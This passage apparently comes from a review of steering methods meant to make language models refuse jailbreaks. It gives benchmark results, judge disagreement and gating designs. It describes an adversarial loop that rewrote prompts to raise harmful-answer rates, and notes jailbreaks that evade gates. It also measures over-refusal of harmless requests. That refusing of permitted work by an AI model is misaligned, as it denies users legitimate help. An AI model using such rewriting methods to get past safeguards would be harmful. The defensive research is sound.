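The researchers built the set to defeat a particular model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the prompts, Qwen3.5-4B-Base answered them, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful. Gemini then rewrote the prompts that failed, using the judge's explanations. One round of rewriting raised the share of harmful answers from 78.7% to 91.3%. After a second judge and human reviewers settled the doubtful cases, the share was 90.3%.

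That model was also the main test subject for REINS. Its 90.3% starting point therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the prompts. The model is also a base model, with almost no trained refusal for steering to strengthen.

Ding and colleagues used two-thirds of the prompts to choose features and settings and kept 300 for testing. They sorted each reply into one of four categories:

- A harmful reply carries out the request, even if it opens with a disclaimer.
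- A refusal clearly declines and leaks no harmful details.
- An "other safe" reply avoids the harmful content without declining, for instance by discussing the topic in general terms.
- A collapsed reply is empty, cut off, repetitive or incoherent.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base:

| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
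| 14 random features set to zero | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 40 features clamped to −1 (labelled as O'Brien and colleagues' method) | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| SAE-SSV, a vector trained in the dictionary's feature space | 78.4% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| CorrSteer | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

REINS cut harmful replies by 64 points and raised refusals by 60 points, so nearly all of its gain came from real refusals. The baseline in the third row is not evidence against amplification, because it amplifies nothing despite its label.

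Attack success rate alone would hide these differences. The clearest example is CorrSteer on AdvBench, a set of mostly undisguised harmful requests on which Ding and colleagues also tested each method. CorrSteer reduced harmful replies from 49.1% to 0.0%, but all of its replies collapsed. On HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests, SAE-SSV reduced harmful replies from 57.0% to 19.6%, but 43.9% of its replies collapsed and only 6.5% were refusals.

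"Other safe" replies also need their own category because, although they do no harm, they do not show that the steering produced a refusal. A small change in the prompt could turn a vague answer into one that is useful to the attacker.

REINS also did well on the easier sets, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, where fewer than 7% of its replies were harmful, more than 70% were refusals, and at most 5.6% collapsed. Ding and colleagues reused the steering strengths chosen on GUISE, but used part of each new set for calibration.

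Results on GUISE were weaker for the other two models. On Qwen3.5-2B-Base, harmful replies fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but refusals reached only 43.9% and 12.8% of replies collapsed. On Gemma-3-1B-IT, the only chat model of the three, harmful replies fell from 82.0% to 51.7% and refusals rose from 3.0% to 21.3%. That model has only a billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how REINS would work on a larger chat model.

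Model size also makes a large difference without steering. Unsteered, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 15.2% of GUISE prompts, a lower rate than the steered 4B model's. The comparison somewhat favours the larger model because the researchers did not revise the prompts to defeat it.

GUISE is also not an adaptive test of REINS, because its rewriting loop ran only against the unsteered model, where a single round added more than 12 points to the attack's success. A natural next test would be to run the same loop against the steered model, which would probably raise the 26.3% figure. Adding a gate to REINS, so that it steers only when a prompt looks harmful, left the safety results nearly unchanged.

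### How much the judge matters

Nearly all of these figures come from automated judges, and judges disagree. Ding and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro re-judge the replies that REINS produced on GUISE. GPT-4o-mini rated 26.3% of the replies harmful, Claude 25.3% and DeepSeek 20.0%. The refusal rate stayed between 61.0% and 63.7% across the judges, so that result is fairly secure.

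The 90.3% starting point for the unsteered 4B model is less certain. Averaged over nine unsteered models, GPT-4o-mini, which helped build the benchmark, rated 72.9% of replies on GUISE as harmful, compared with 54.7% for Claude and 46.3% for DeepSeek. Ding and colleagues do not separately report Claude's and DeepSeek's figures for the unsteered 4B model. If those figures are well below 90.3%, REINS reduced the share of harmful replies by less than 64 percentage points.

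Changing the judge can even change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Majority voting among several judges does not resolve this, since *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that no judging strategy clearly agrees best with people.

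Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 model replies. One of them, the HarmBench classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to score GCG, caught 97.4% of the replies that people labeled harmful, but people had labeled only 83.5% of the replies it flagged as harmful. Those rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies.

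GCG's success rate against Phi-3 Mini fell to 3.25%, well below 16%, so the classifier must make far fewer mistakes on the steered model's replies than on Gao's sample. It probably recognizes plain refusals easily. False alarms may therefore inflate the unsteered rate more than the steered one and somewhat exaggerate the benefit of steering, but they could not plausibly account for a fall from 53.75% to 3.25%.

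General-purpose chat models used as judges had the opposite weakness. The three small ones that Gao tested, with up to 7 billion parameters, caught 6% to 65% of harmful replies. Adding one refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed 39% to 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 0.4% of cases.

Kazei found that a steered model can open with a refusal and then answer anyway. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would count such replies as safe, so this weakness matters especially for refusal steering. The size of the error is unknown for the PAIR attacks on Phi-3 Mini, because GPT-4o judged them and Gao did not test GPT-4o. Ding and colleagues guarded against this error by auditing the judge's labels, counting any reply that refused and then gave harmful details as harmful, and checking 30 replies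 per method by hand.

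## What amplification costs on harmless prompts

Steering the model on every prompt also makes it refuse some harmless requests and answer others less accurately. Weak steering does little harm, but beyond a certain strength both problems grow much faster than the protection against jailbreaks.

### Phi-3 Mini at high clamp values

O'Brien and colleagues measured over-refusal on the safe prompts in WildGuard and XSTest, and general ability on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

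| Set-up | WildGuard: safe prompts refused | XSTest: safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 67.20% | 83.50% |
| System prompt with attention steering | 56.40% | 71.50% | 56.30% | 63.80% | 69.10% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
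| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |
| Feature 20528 clamped to 12 | 19.47% | 34.40% | 57.51% | 55.21% | 76.88% |
| Both features clamped to 12 | 90.26% | 69.60% | 25.97% | 53.18% | 8.34% |

Raising the clamp on feature 22373 from 10 to 12 raised the model's refusal rate on WildGuard's unsafe prompts by about 5 percentage points. It also raised over-refusal by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

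The WildGuard percentages fit a set of 945 safe prompts. On that basis, the unsteered model refused 57 of them and the steered model refused 384 at a clamp of 10 and 646 at 12. These are the changes from the unsteered model in numbers of prompts:

| Steering | Extra unsafe prompts refused | Extra safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 20528 clamped to 12 | about 157 | 127 |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | about 244 | 327 |
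| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | about 284 | 589 |

Of the three settings, only feature 20528 added more correct refusals than wrong ones. It added fewer correct refusals than feature 22373, but it also caused less over-refusal and reduced mathematics performance less. Its MMLU score, however, was about the same as that of feature 22373 at a clamp of 10.

Nearly half of WildGuard's prompts are unsafe, whereas most people who use a chat model have no harmful purpose. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts were harmful and the WildGuard rates applied, clamping feature 22373 to 12 would add about 38 correct refusals and about 6,170 wrong ones. The real number of wrong refusals would probably be lower, because some of WildGuard's safe prompts imitate the style of a jailbreak, such as one that asks the model to play a marine biologist working for Greenpeace.

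The system prompt left all three benchmark scores roughly unchanged. It did increase over-refusal, and on XSTest the increase was larger than with the strongest clamp on feature 22373. In these tests, every defence made the model refuse more harmless prompts, but only the two that changed its internal computation made it substantially worse at unrelated questions.

For Phi-3 Mini, the settings that reduced benchmark scores least were the low clamps on both features that O'Brien and colleagues used against GCG attacks. At a clamp of 4, MMLU fell by 3 points to 65.79%, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K rose slightly. At 6, MMLU was 61.67%, TruthfulQA 61.75% and GSM8K 81.65%. O'Brien and colleagues did not report over-refusal at these settings, so the full effect of their best defence on harmless prompts is unknown.

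### Smaller doses in Llama 3.1 8B

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, O'Brien and colleagues published results over a range of clamp values. These are the figures for feature 28305:

| Clamp | WildGuard: unsafe prompts refused | WildGuard: safe prompts refused | XSTest: safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 8.00% | 67.95% | 68.71% | 78.85% |
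| 0.5 | 63.93% | 3.92% | 8.40% | 67.56% | 69.41% | 83.32% |
| 1.0 | 67.51% | 5.40% | 8.40% | 66.84% | 69.36% | 83.93% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 5.60% | 65.56% | 68.97% | 81.43% |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 6.80% | 63.38% | 67.26% | 76.57% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 8.00% | 59.09% | 64.59% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 9.60% | 53.13% | 60.25% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 15.20% | 40.04% | 53.53% | 0.38% |

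At a clamp of 1.5, the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by 13 points. MMLU accuracy fell by about 2 points, over-refusal on WildGuard rose by about 4, and GSM8K accuracy did not fall. Doubling the clamp to 3.0 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by only 9 more points, while GSM8K accuracy fell to 7.05%.

The paper's summary table for Llama lists over-refusal on XSTest at a clamp of 2.5 as 60.65%, but the full results give 8.00%. The higher figure is almost certainly a copying error, since it is identical to the GSM8K score at that setting, while 8.00% is in line with the values on either side. Using the 8.00% figure, steering at 2.5 caused no extra over-refusal on XSTest.

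The mathematics score may drop so suddenly because a GSM8K answer is a chain of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a solution needed eight correct steps, an accuracy of 79% would mean getting each step right about 97% of the time, and an accuracy of 7% would mean about 72%. A moderate loss of reliability at each step could therefore cause a large drop in the final score. But tasks with long answers do not always lose the most accuracy. Amplifying feature 20528 lowered Phi-3 Mini's score by 11 points on MMLU and only 6 on GSM8K.

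The damage also depends on which feature the researchers amplify. Clamping Llama's other refusal feature, 22992, at 3.0 cut the TruthfulQA score to 23.97%, while clamping feature 28305 at the same value left it at 60.25%. Both features ruined GSM8K scores at that setting. Higher clamps on feature 22992 pushed scores below chance, to 3.69% on MMLU and 0.00% on TruthfulQA at a clamp of 6, so most of those replies can't have contained a valid answer.

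Refusal rates at such settings mean little. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp on feature 22992 from 6 to 8, refusals of WildGuard's safe prompts apparently fell from 56.72% to 0.11%, even though the model still refused 87.67% of the unsafe ones. Either this is another error or the classifier could not interpret the model's text.

Steering Llama with a low clamp gave the best always-on result in the paper, but O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on single-message prompts. At a clamp of 1.5, the model still failed to refuse 27% of the unsafe prompts. On Phi-3 Mini, low clamps on a single feature did little to stop PAIR attacks, and the same may be true of Llama.

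### Which questions the steered model gets wrong

If steering made the model nervous about sensitive topics, the losses on MMLU should be concentrated in subjects such as medicine, law and security. O'Brien and colleagues compared Phi-3 Mini's accuracy with and without steering in all 57 subjects, and it fell in every one. These are some of the results:

| MMLU subject | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
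| High school world history | 81.43% | 27.00% |
| Professional medicine | 73.53% | 26.10% |
| High school biology | 81.94% | 45.48% |
| World religions | 74.27% | 52.05% |
| Professional law | 49.15% | 26.01% |
| Anatomy | 62.96% | 50.37% |
| College mathematics | 35.00% | 30.00% |

The small loss in college mathematics is misleading because Phi-3 Mini started only slightly above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A fairer measure is how much of the accuracy above 25% remained after amplification. That was about a quarter overall, two-thirds in anatomy, and almost nothing in world history.

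The model's accuracy fell most in the three high school history subjects. It dropped to about the level of guessing in each of them, and also in professional medicine and professional law. Questions in these subjects tend to be long because they quote a historical source or describe a case. A clamp that acts on every token may do more harm on longer questions, but O'Brien and colleagues did not analyse their results by length.

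The steered model also chose answer C far more often than A, B or D, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly among the four. That suggests that it often ignored the question. If it had answered a share q of the questions without regard to their content and the rest as well as before, its score would be

25q + 68.8(1 − q) = 35.98

which gives q ≈ 0.75. In reality the steered model probably had some partial knowledge on many questions, but the size of the loss is equivalent to throwing away three questions in four.

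Scores appear to have fallen least on TruthfulQA, but this may also be an effect of guessing. The example prompts ask the model to label a statement true or false, so guessing would score about 50% if the two were equally common. Phi-3 Mini scored between 53% and 56% at each of the three strongest settings, so these settings may have destroyed most of the ability that the benchmark measures.

Some of the steered model's errors on GSM8K are very large. One problem is to find how many units are empty in a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, when three-quarters of the units are occupied. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270.

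### Could the wrong answers be hidden refusals?

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the steered Phi-3 Mini's benchmark answers and found none, so they thought over-refusal was not an obvious cause of the lost accuracy. More recent work shows that multiple-choice tests are a poor place to look for refusals.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B without steering. They asked each model the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP, which cover hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and then asked the same questions with the options removed. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. In multiple-choice form, the models answered the questions they had refused in open form about as accurately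 as the rest.

To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They varied the instructions and measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question left this probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut the probability from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference.

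They also followed the two processes through Llama's layers. On open questions, the refusal signal built up gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal signal never formed. At layer 11, the activations for questions the model usually refused had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form.

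Switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The effect was small and did not appear in Qwen.

O'Brien and colleagues' MMLU prompts required the model to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter, and their TruthfulQA prompts required a single word, "True" or "False". If such instructions also suppress refusal under steering, the clamp could have pushed Phi-3 Mini strongly towards refusing without producing a visible refusal, and might have caused wrong answers instead. This is only a possibility, because Epifantsev and colleagues studied hazardous questions and unsteered models.

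GSM8K gives better evidence because its prompts let the model write out its reasoning, which left room for a refusal to appear. At a clamp of 12, accuracy fell by 47 points with no refusals, so hidden refusals are unlikely to explain that loss. However, the prompt contained eight worked examples, which encourage the model to continue the same pattern rather than refuse.

A direct test would be to ask the steered model MMLU questions without the answer options and count the refusals. Until someone does this, MMLU scores are very weak evidence of how often a steered model would refuse a harmless factual question in conversation. The check for refusals also covered only Phi-3 Mini, so Llama's near-zero scores at high clamp values could come from refusals, broken text or both.

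### A control with a philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than people had assumed. Another explanation is that strongly amplifying almost any feature damages the model. To distinguish between these explanations, they amplified feature 216, the Western philosophy feature, which has no obvious connection to safety.

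Amplifying it also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal feature did. This suggests that feature steering itself causes the damage, as O'Brien and colleagues conclude in the body of the paper.

They also published six randomly chosen replies from the philosophy-steered model. One correctly gave the location of the United Nations headquarters, but the other five turned to philosophy. Asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created them. It answered a question about cancelling a phone subscription with Kant's idea of the self, and a request for help with counterfeiting money with remarks on trust and the nature of value.

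The last reply is harmless only because it is irrelevant. In O'Brien and colleagues' search for features, the WildGuard classifier labeled 30% of replies to safe prompts as refusals when this feature was steered, against about 6% without steering. Some of those may have been off-topic replies like these. If so, the over-refusal figures for strong clamps on the refusal features may also include off-topic replies.

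The control is limited to a single feature, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try random directions of the same length. The damage depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. Clamping feature 22373 or 20528 to 12 moves a token by the same distance if the feature was inactive, but clamping 22373 cut GSM8K accuracy to 35.56%, while clamping 20528 cut it only to 76.88%. Reconstruction errors are an unlikely cause, because Phi-3 Mini lost little when it ran with the autoencoder and no steering. Multiplying feature 22373 instead of clamping it did not prevent the losses.

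O'Brien and colleagues say they have only described the damage and cannot explain its mechanism. By their summary, Anthropic researchers had already found, in a 2024 case study on using feature steering to reduce social bias, that steering could produce the intended behaviour but could also harm overall performance. The two projects used different models, benchmarks and ways of finding features, so the problem is probably not limited to refusal or to Phi-3 Mini.

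### Instruction following under CC-Delta

Assogba and colleagues found a different pattern of losses with CC-Delta. The table gives results when no measure of ability could fall by more than 10 points, and when there was no limit. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how little useful harmful content the model gave in response to jailbreak prompts. Fluency is a language model's rating of how readable the replies were.

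| Model | Steering | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 53.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| | Up to 10 points lost | 63.3 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 |
| | No limit | 99.6 | 25.5 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 56.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| | Up to 10 points lost | 70.5 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| | No limit | 98.9 | 24.3 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.5 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
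| | Up to 10 points lost | 74.1 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 95.9 |
| | No limit | 99.3 | 29.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 53.3 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| | Up to 10 points lost | 70.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 92.0 |
| | No limit | 99.2 | 30.0 | 73.4 | 6.1 |

With the 10-point limit, IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points in every model and MMLU scores by less than 3. Assogba and colleagues found that, across many settings, IFEval scores declined roughly linearly as safety improved. They suggest that resisting jailbreaks and following instructions are closely linked.

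This fits Wei and colleagues' account of jailbreaks as prompts that put a model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its safety training. The way CC-Delta builds its vector may add to the problem, because the vector pushes the model to treat a request as if the surrounding text were absent. In many ordinary prompts, that text contains instructions the user wants followed, such as a length or a format.

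The unlimited settings show how much damage a multiple-choice test can miss. Llama's replies became unreadable, with a fluency of 0.0, and its IFEval score fell by about two-thirds, yet it lost less than 4 points on MMLU. Qwen lost less than 1 point. Gemma 2 9B was the exception, losing about 31. Fluency is an imperfect measure of the cost to ordinary users because Assogba and colleagues rated replies to harmful requests, but IFEval uses harmless instructions.

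It is unclear why MMLU scores held up so well with CC-Delta but fell so far under O'Brien and colleagues' clamps. CC-Delta steers in the middle of the network instead of at layer 6, spreads the steering over more features, and skips special tokens. Any of these differences could matter, and the two teams may also have scored MMLU differently.

Assogba and colleagues also tested over-refusal with OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They tested each setting on about 16,000 prompts from all ten categories. As safety improved, the model's compliance with these prompts fell more slowly than its IFEval or fluency scores. CC-Delta's main drawback therefore seems to be that the model follows instructions less exactly, with over-refusal a smaller problem.

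A simple reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly was a strong alternative to CC-Delta, with little loss of capability. On Llama it raised the safety score to 77.3, more than CC-Delta did within the 10-point limit, and left IFEval and MMLU almost unchanged. On the other three models, CC-Delta scored 3 to 7 points higher on safety than the reminder but lost 7 to 9 points on IFEval, while the reminder lost almost nothing. CC-Delta's clear advantage is that developers can increase its effect far beyond that of a reminder.

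### REINS without a gate

Ding and colleagues measured the effects of steering every prompt with REINS. They used IFEval, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MT-Bench (open-ended conversations scored out of 10). To measure over-refusal, they used the safe request paired with each of their disguised harmful requests.

| Measure on Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Unsteered | REINS on every prompt |
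|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 35.1% |
| Multiple-choice answers that changed | 0% | 26.4% |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | 3.15 |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 41.7% | 21.4% |
| Matched safe prompts refused | 3.67% | 22.33% |
| Matched safe prompts with collapsed replies | 8.00% | 11.00% |

With REINS, the IFEval score halved and the MT-Bench score fell by more than half, though Ding and colleagues describe these losses on free text as "some reduction". Scores on the two multiple-choice tests fell by only about 5 points each, so REINS would look nearly harmless to general ability if judged on those tests alone.

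The results for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base show even more clearly that accuracy scores can hide changes in a model's answers. With REINS on, its MMLU-Pro score moved from 27.1% to 27.5% and its GPQA score from 26.7% to 26.5%, yet 41.3% of its answers changed, which is a substantial effect. The scores barely moved because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and others went from one wrong answer to another.

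These multiple-choice results may understate the accuracy lost if REINS were always on. REINS selects harm features separately for each harmful prompt, and Ding and colleagues applied each of those selections to the same 100 exam questions. In actual use, REINS would use the model's own draft answer to each exam question to choose which features to switch off, which could remove features the model needs to answer correctly.

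Ding and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost ability by adding a gate, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they steered only on prompts that a classifier judged unsafe.

### Using a feature to reduce over-refusal

In *Single Feature Tips the Balance* (2025), Deng, Nie and colleagues looked for autoencoder features that influence whether a chat model refuses. They added the decoder directions of single features to the residual stream at chosen layers and observed the effect on refusals. Some features were associated with triggering refusals, others with complying safely, and others with complying with harmful requests.

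Steering with one feature reportedly reduced over-refusal while maintaining safety and general ability, and worked better than earlier methods using dense vectors. If that result holds up, feature steering does not have to damage a model. But the result does not show that developers can increase refusal with as little damage. A model that wrongly refuses a harmless question may be close to answering it, so a little steering could be enough, whereas a jailbreak is designed to move the model well away from refusal.

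## Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Most of the damage from amplification comes from steering prompts that did not need it. Conditional steering adds a gate, a test that switches the steering on only when a prompt looks harmful. If v is the shift that steering makes to a token's residual-stream vector x, the gated version is

x′ = x + g × v

where g is 1 if the gate opens for the prompt and 0 if it stays closed. With the gate closed, the model runs exactly as it would without steering. The cost on harmless prompts therefore depends on how often the gate opens by mistake, and the protection depends on how many harmful prompts it misses.

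### A separate classifier as the gate

O'Brien and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to decide when to steer Phi-3 Mini. WildGuard is a version of Mistral 7B, so it has more parameters than the model they steered. When it labelled a prompt unsafe, they clamped feature 22373 to 12. Otherwise Phi-3 Mini ran without the autoencoder.

| Measure | No steering | Always steered | Steered behind the gate |
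|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: unsafe prompts refused | 58.33% | 96.02% | 85.90% |
| WildGuard: safe prompts refused | 6.03% | 68.36% | 9.10% |
| XSTest: unsafe prompts refused | 90.50% | 94.00% | 94.50% |
| XSTest: safe prompts refused | 21.60% | 45.60% | 22.00% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 35.98% | 66.19% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 53.82% | 65.65% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 35.56% | 84.69% |

On WildGuard, gated steering added about 208 correct refusals and 29 wrong ones, compared with 284 and 589 for constant steering. With gated steering, the MMLU score was still 2.6 points below the unsteered score. Steering would explain this drop if the gate had opened on about 8% of the MMLU questions, but the GSM8K score rose by a similar amount, so the drop may be noise.

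The WildGuard results probably overstate how well the gate works, because the classifier and the test set come from the same project, and the classifier also judged which replies on that test set were refusals. XSTest is a more independent check because GPT-4o judged the replies. On XSTest, gated steering made the model refuse only one more of the 250 safe prompts.

### How the gate's errors determine the results

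Let m be the share of harmful prompts that the gate misses and f the share of safe prompts for which it opens by mistake. If these errors are unrelated to whether the model would refuse a given prompt, then

unsafe prompts refused = (1 − m) × always-steered rate + m × unsteered rate

safe prompts refused = f × always-steered rate + (1 − f) × unsteered rate

Putting in the WildGuard figures gives

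85.90 = 96.02(1 − m) + 58.33m, so m ≈ 0.27

9.10 = 68.36f + 6.03(1 − f), so f ≈ 0.05

Out of 100 harmful prompts, the gate opens for 73, and the steered model refuses about 70 of them. The unsteered model refuses about 16 of the other 27, for a total of about 86 refusals. Out of 100 safe prompts, the gate opens for 5, and the steered model refuses about 3 of them. The unsteered model refuses about 6 of the other 95, for a total of about 9.

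The assumption that the errors are unrelated is doubtful, because a well-disguised prompt may get past both the classifier and the model's refusal training. In the extreme case, where the model would refuse every missed prompt if steered and none if unsteered, a miss rate of 10% would be enough to produce the same results. O'Brien and colleagues also attribute the lost refusals to unsafe prompts that the classifier labelled safe.

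Even a 5% false-alarm rate matters when harmful prompts are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, steering with the gate would still add about 304 wrong refusals and 28 correct ones, compared with about 6,170 and 38 without the gate.

### A gate built from the autoencoder's features

REINS-Gate needs no second model, because it uses the sparse autoencoders that REINS already has at each layer. Ding and colleagues build it in four steps:

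1. Run each calibration prompt through the model and average every feature's activation over the prompt's tokens. For the 4B model this gives a list of about 655,000 numbers, one for each feature at each layer.
2. Average these lists over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Keep the 256 entries with the largest differences, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. Call the result w.
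4. Score each new prompt by the cosine similarity between its own list and w, and open the gate if the score reaches a threshold.

They set the threshold to the value that opens the gate for the largest number of harmful prompts while opening it for no more than 10% of the harmless calibration prompts.

As an invented example, three features might have average activations of (2, 1, 0.5) on harmful prompts and (0.5, 1, 1.5) on harmless ones. The difference is (1.5, 0, −1). A new prompt with averages of (1.8, 1, 0.4) has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with that difference, while one with (0.4, 1, 1.6) has a similarity of −0.29. A threshold of 0.2 would turn on steering for only the first prompt.

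On the test prompts, the gate opened for 99.3% of the harmful ones and 3.5% of the harmless ones. The results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base were these:

| Measure | No steering | REINS on every prompt | REINS-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to disguised requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Refusals of disguised requests | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Multiple-choice answers that changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
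| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 41.7% | 21.4% | 41.4% |
| Matched safe prompts refused | 3.67% | 22.33% | 4.67% |

The gate's error rates again explain the rate of harmful replies, since 0.993 × 26.3% + 0.007 × 90.3% gives 26.7%. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, the gate opened for 98.7% of harmful prompts and 4.7% of harmless ones. Gating cut the share of changed answers from 41.3% to 1.6% and raised harmful replies by less than a percentage point.

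This gate looks far more accurate than the WildGuard classifier, but its test was easier. Ding and colleagues calibrated and tested it on separate parts of GUISE that cover the same kinds of scenario. In some of the published pairs, the harmful prompt is a long assignment with a role and detailed instructions, while its safe partner is a short factual question, so the gate may have learned to recognize style as well as harm. Results for REINS-Gate on the other sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, would help to settle this, but Ding and colleagues discuss only ungated REINS on those.

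### Gates for dense steering

Conditional steering began with dense vectors. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses one vector to detect harmful prompts and another to cause refusal. They computed the detection vector c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions, taking the main direction along which the model's activations on the two sets vary. The gate compares an activation h with its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c:

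similarity = cos(h, proj_c h) = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

In practice they also apply a tanh function to the projection. They use an automated search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful requests, up from 19.3%, but only 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Developers can also combine several detection vectors, for example to refuse hate speech or legal questions. They can also reverse the test so that the model answers only health questions.

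The harmless prompts in that test came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless calibration prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried CAST on more varied tasks, and it scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems in all three models. They attribute this to the gate treating mathematics problems as malicious. Yet on Llama 3.1 8B, the same gate hardly affected responses to the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. A low false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on others. However, Sheng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and different calibration prompts might have avoided the failure.

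AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no gate with a matrix Δ that computes a separate shift for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ should give a shift of almost zero on harmless prompts and the full refusal vector r on harmful ones. For the first property, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which these are close to zero. Because real activations are never exactly zero in these directions, they treat the smallest values as zero and call the directions the null space. They make Δ respond only to the part of an activation that lies in the null space, then fit it by regularized least squares so that it turns activations on harmful prompts into r.

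Suppose that harmless activations in a two-dimensional model all lie along the first axis, such as (3, 0) and (5, 0). The null space is then the second axis. If a harmful prompt gives (2, 4) and r is (−0.6, −0.8), the matrix

Δ = [0, −0.15; 0, −0.2]

turns (2, 4) into r and (3, 0) into zero. A slightly unusual harmless prompt at (3, 0.2) gets only 5% of the full push, whereas an ordinary gate would apply either all of it or none.

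Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Steering | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

AlphaSteer did as well on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, resisting more than 97% of the jailbreaks with little loss on other measures. Sheng and colleagues caution that they don't know how well it works on larger models or reasoning models.

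### Jailbreaks that get past the gate

If the classifier doesn't flag a jailbreak, steering stays off and the jailbreak has to defeat only the model's original refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect gated steering to inherit its classifier's weaknesses. They tested the gate only on single messages, so there are no gated results for Crescendo, PAIR or GCG.

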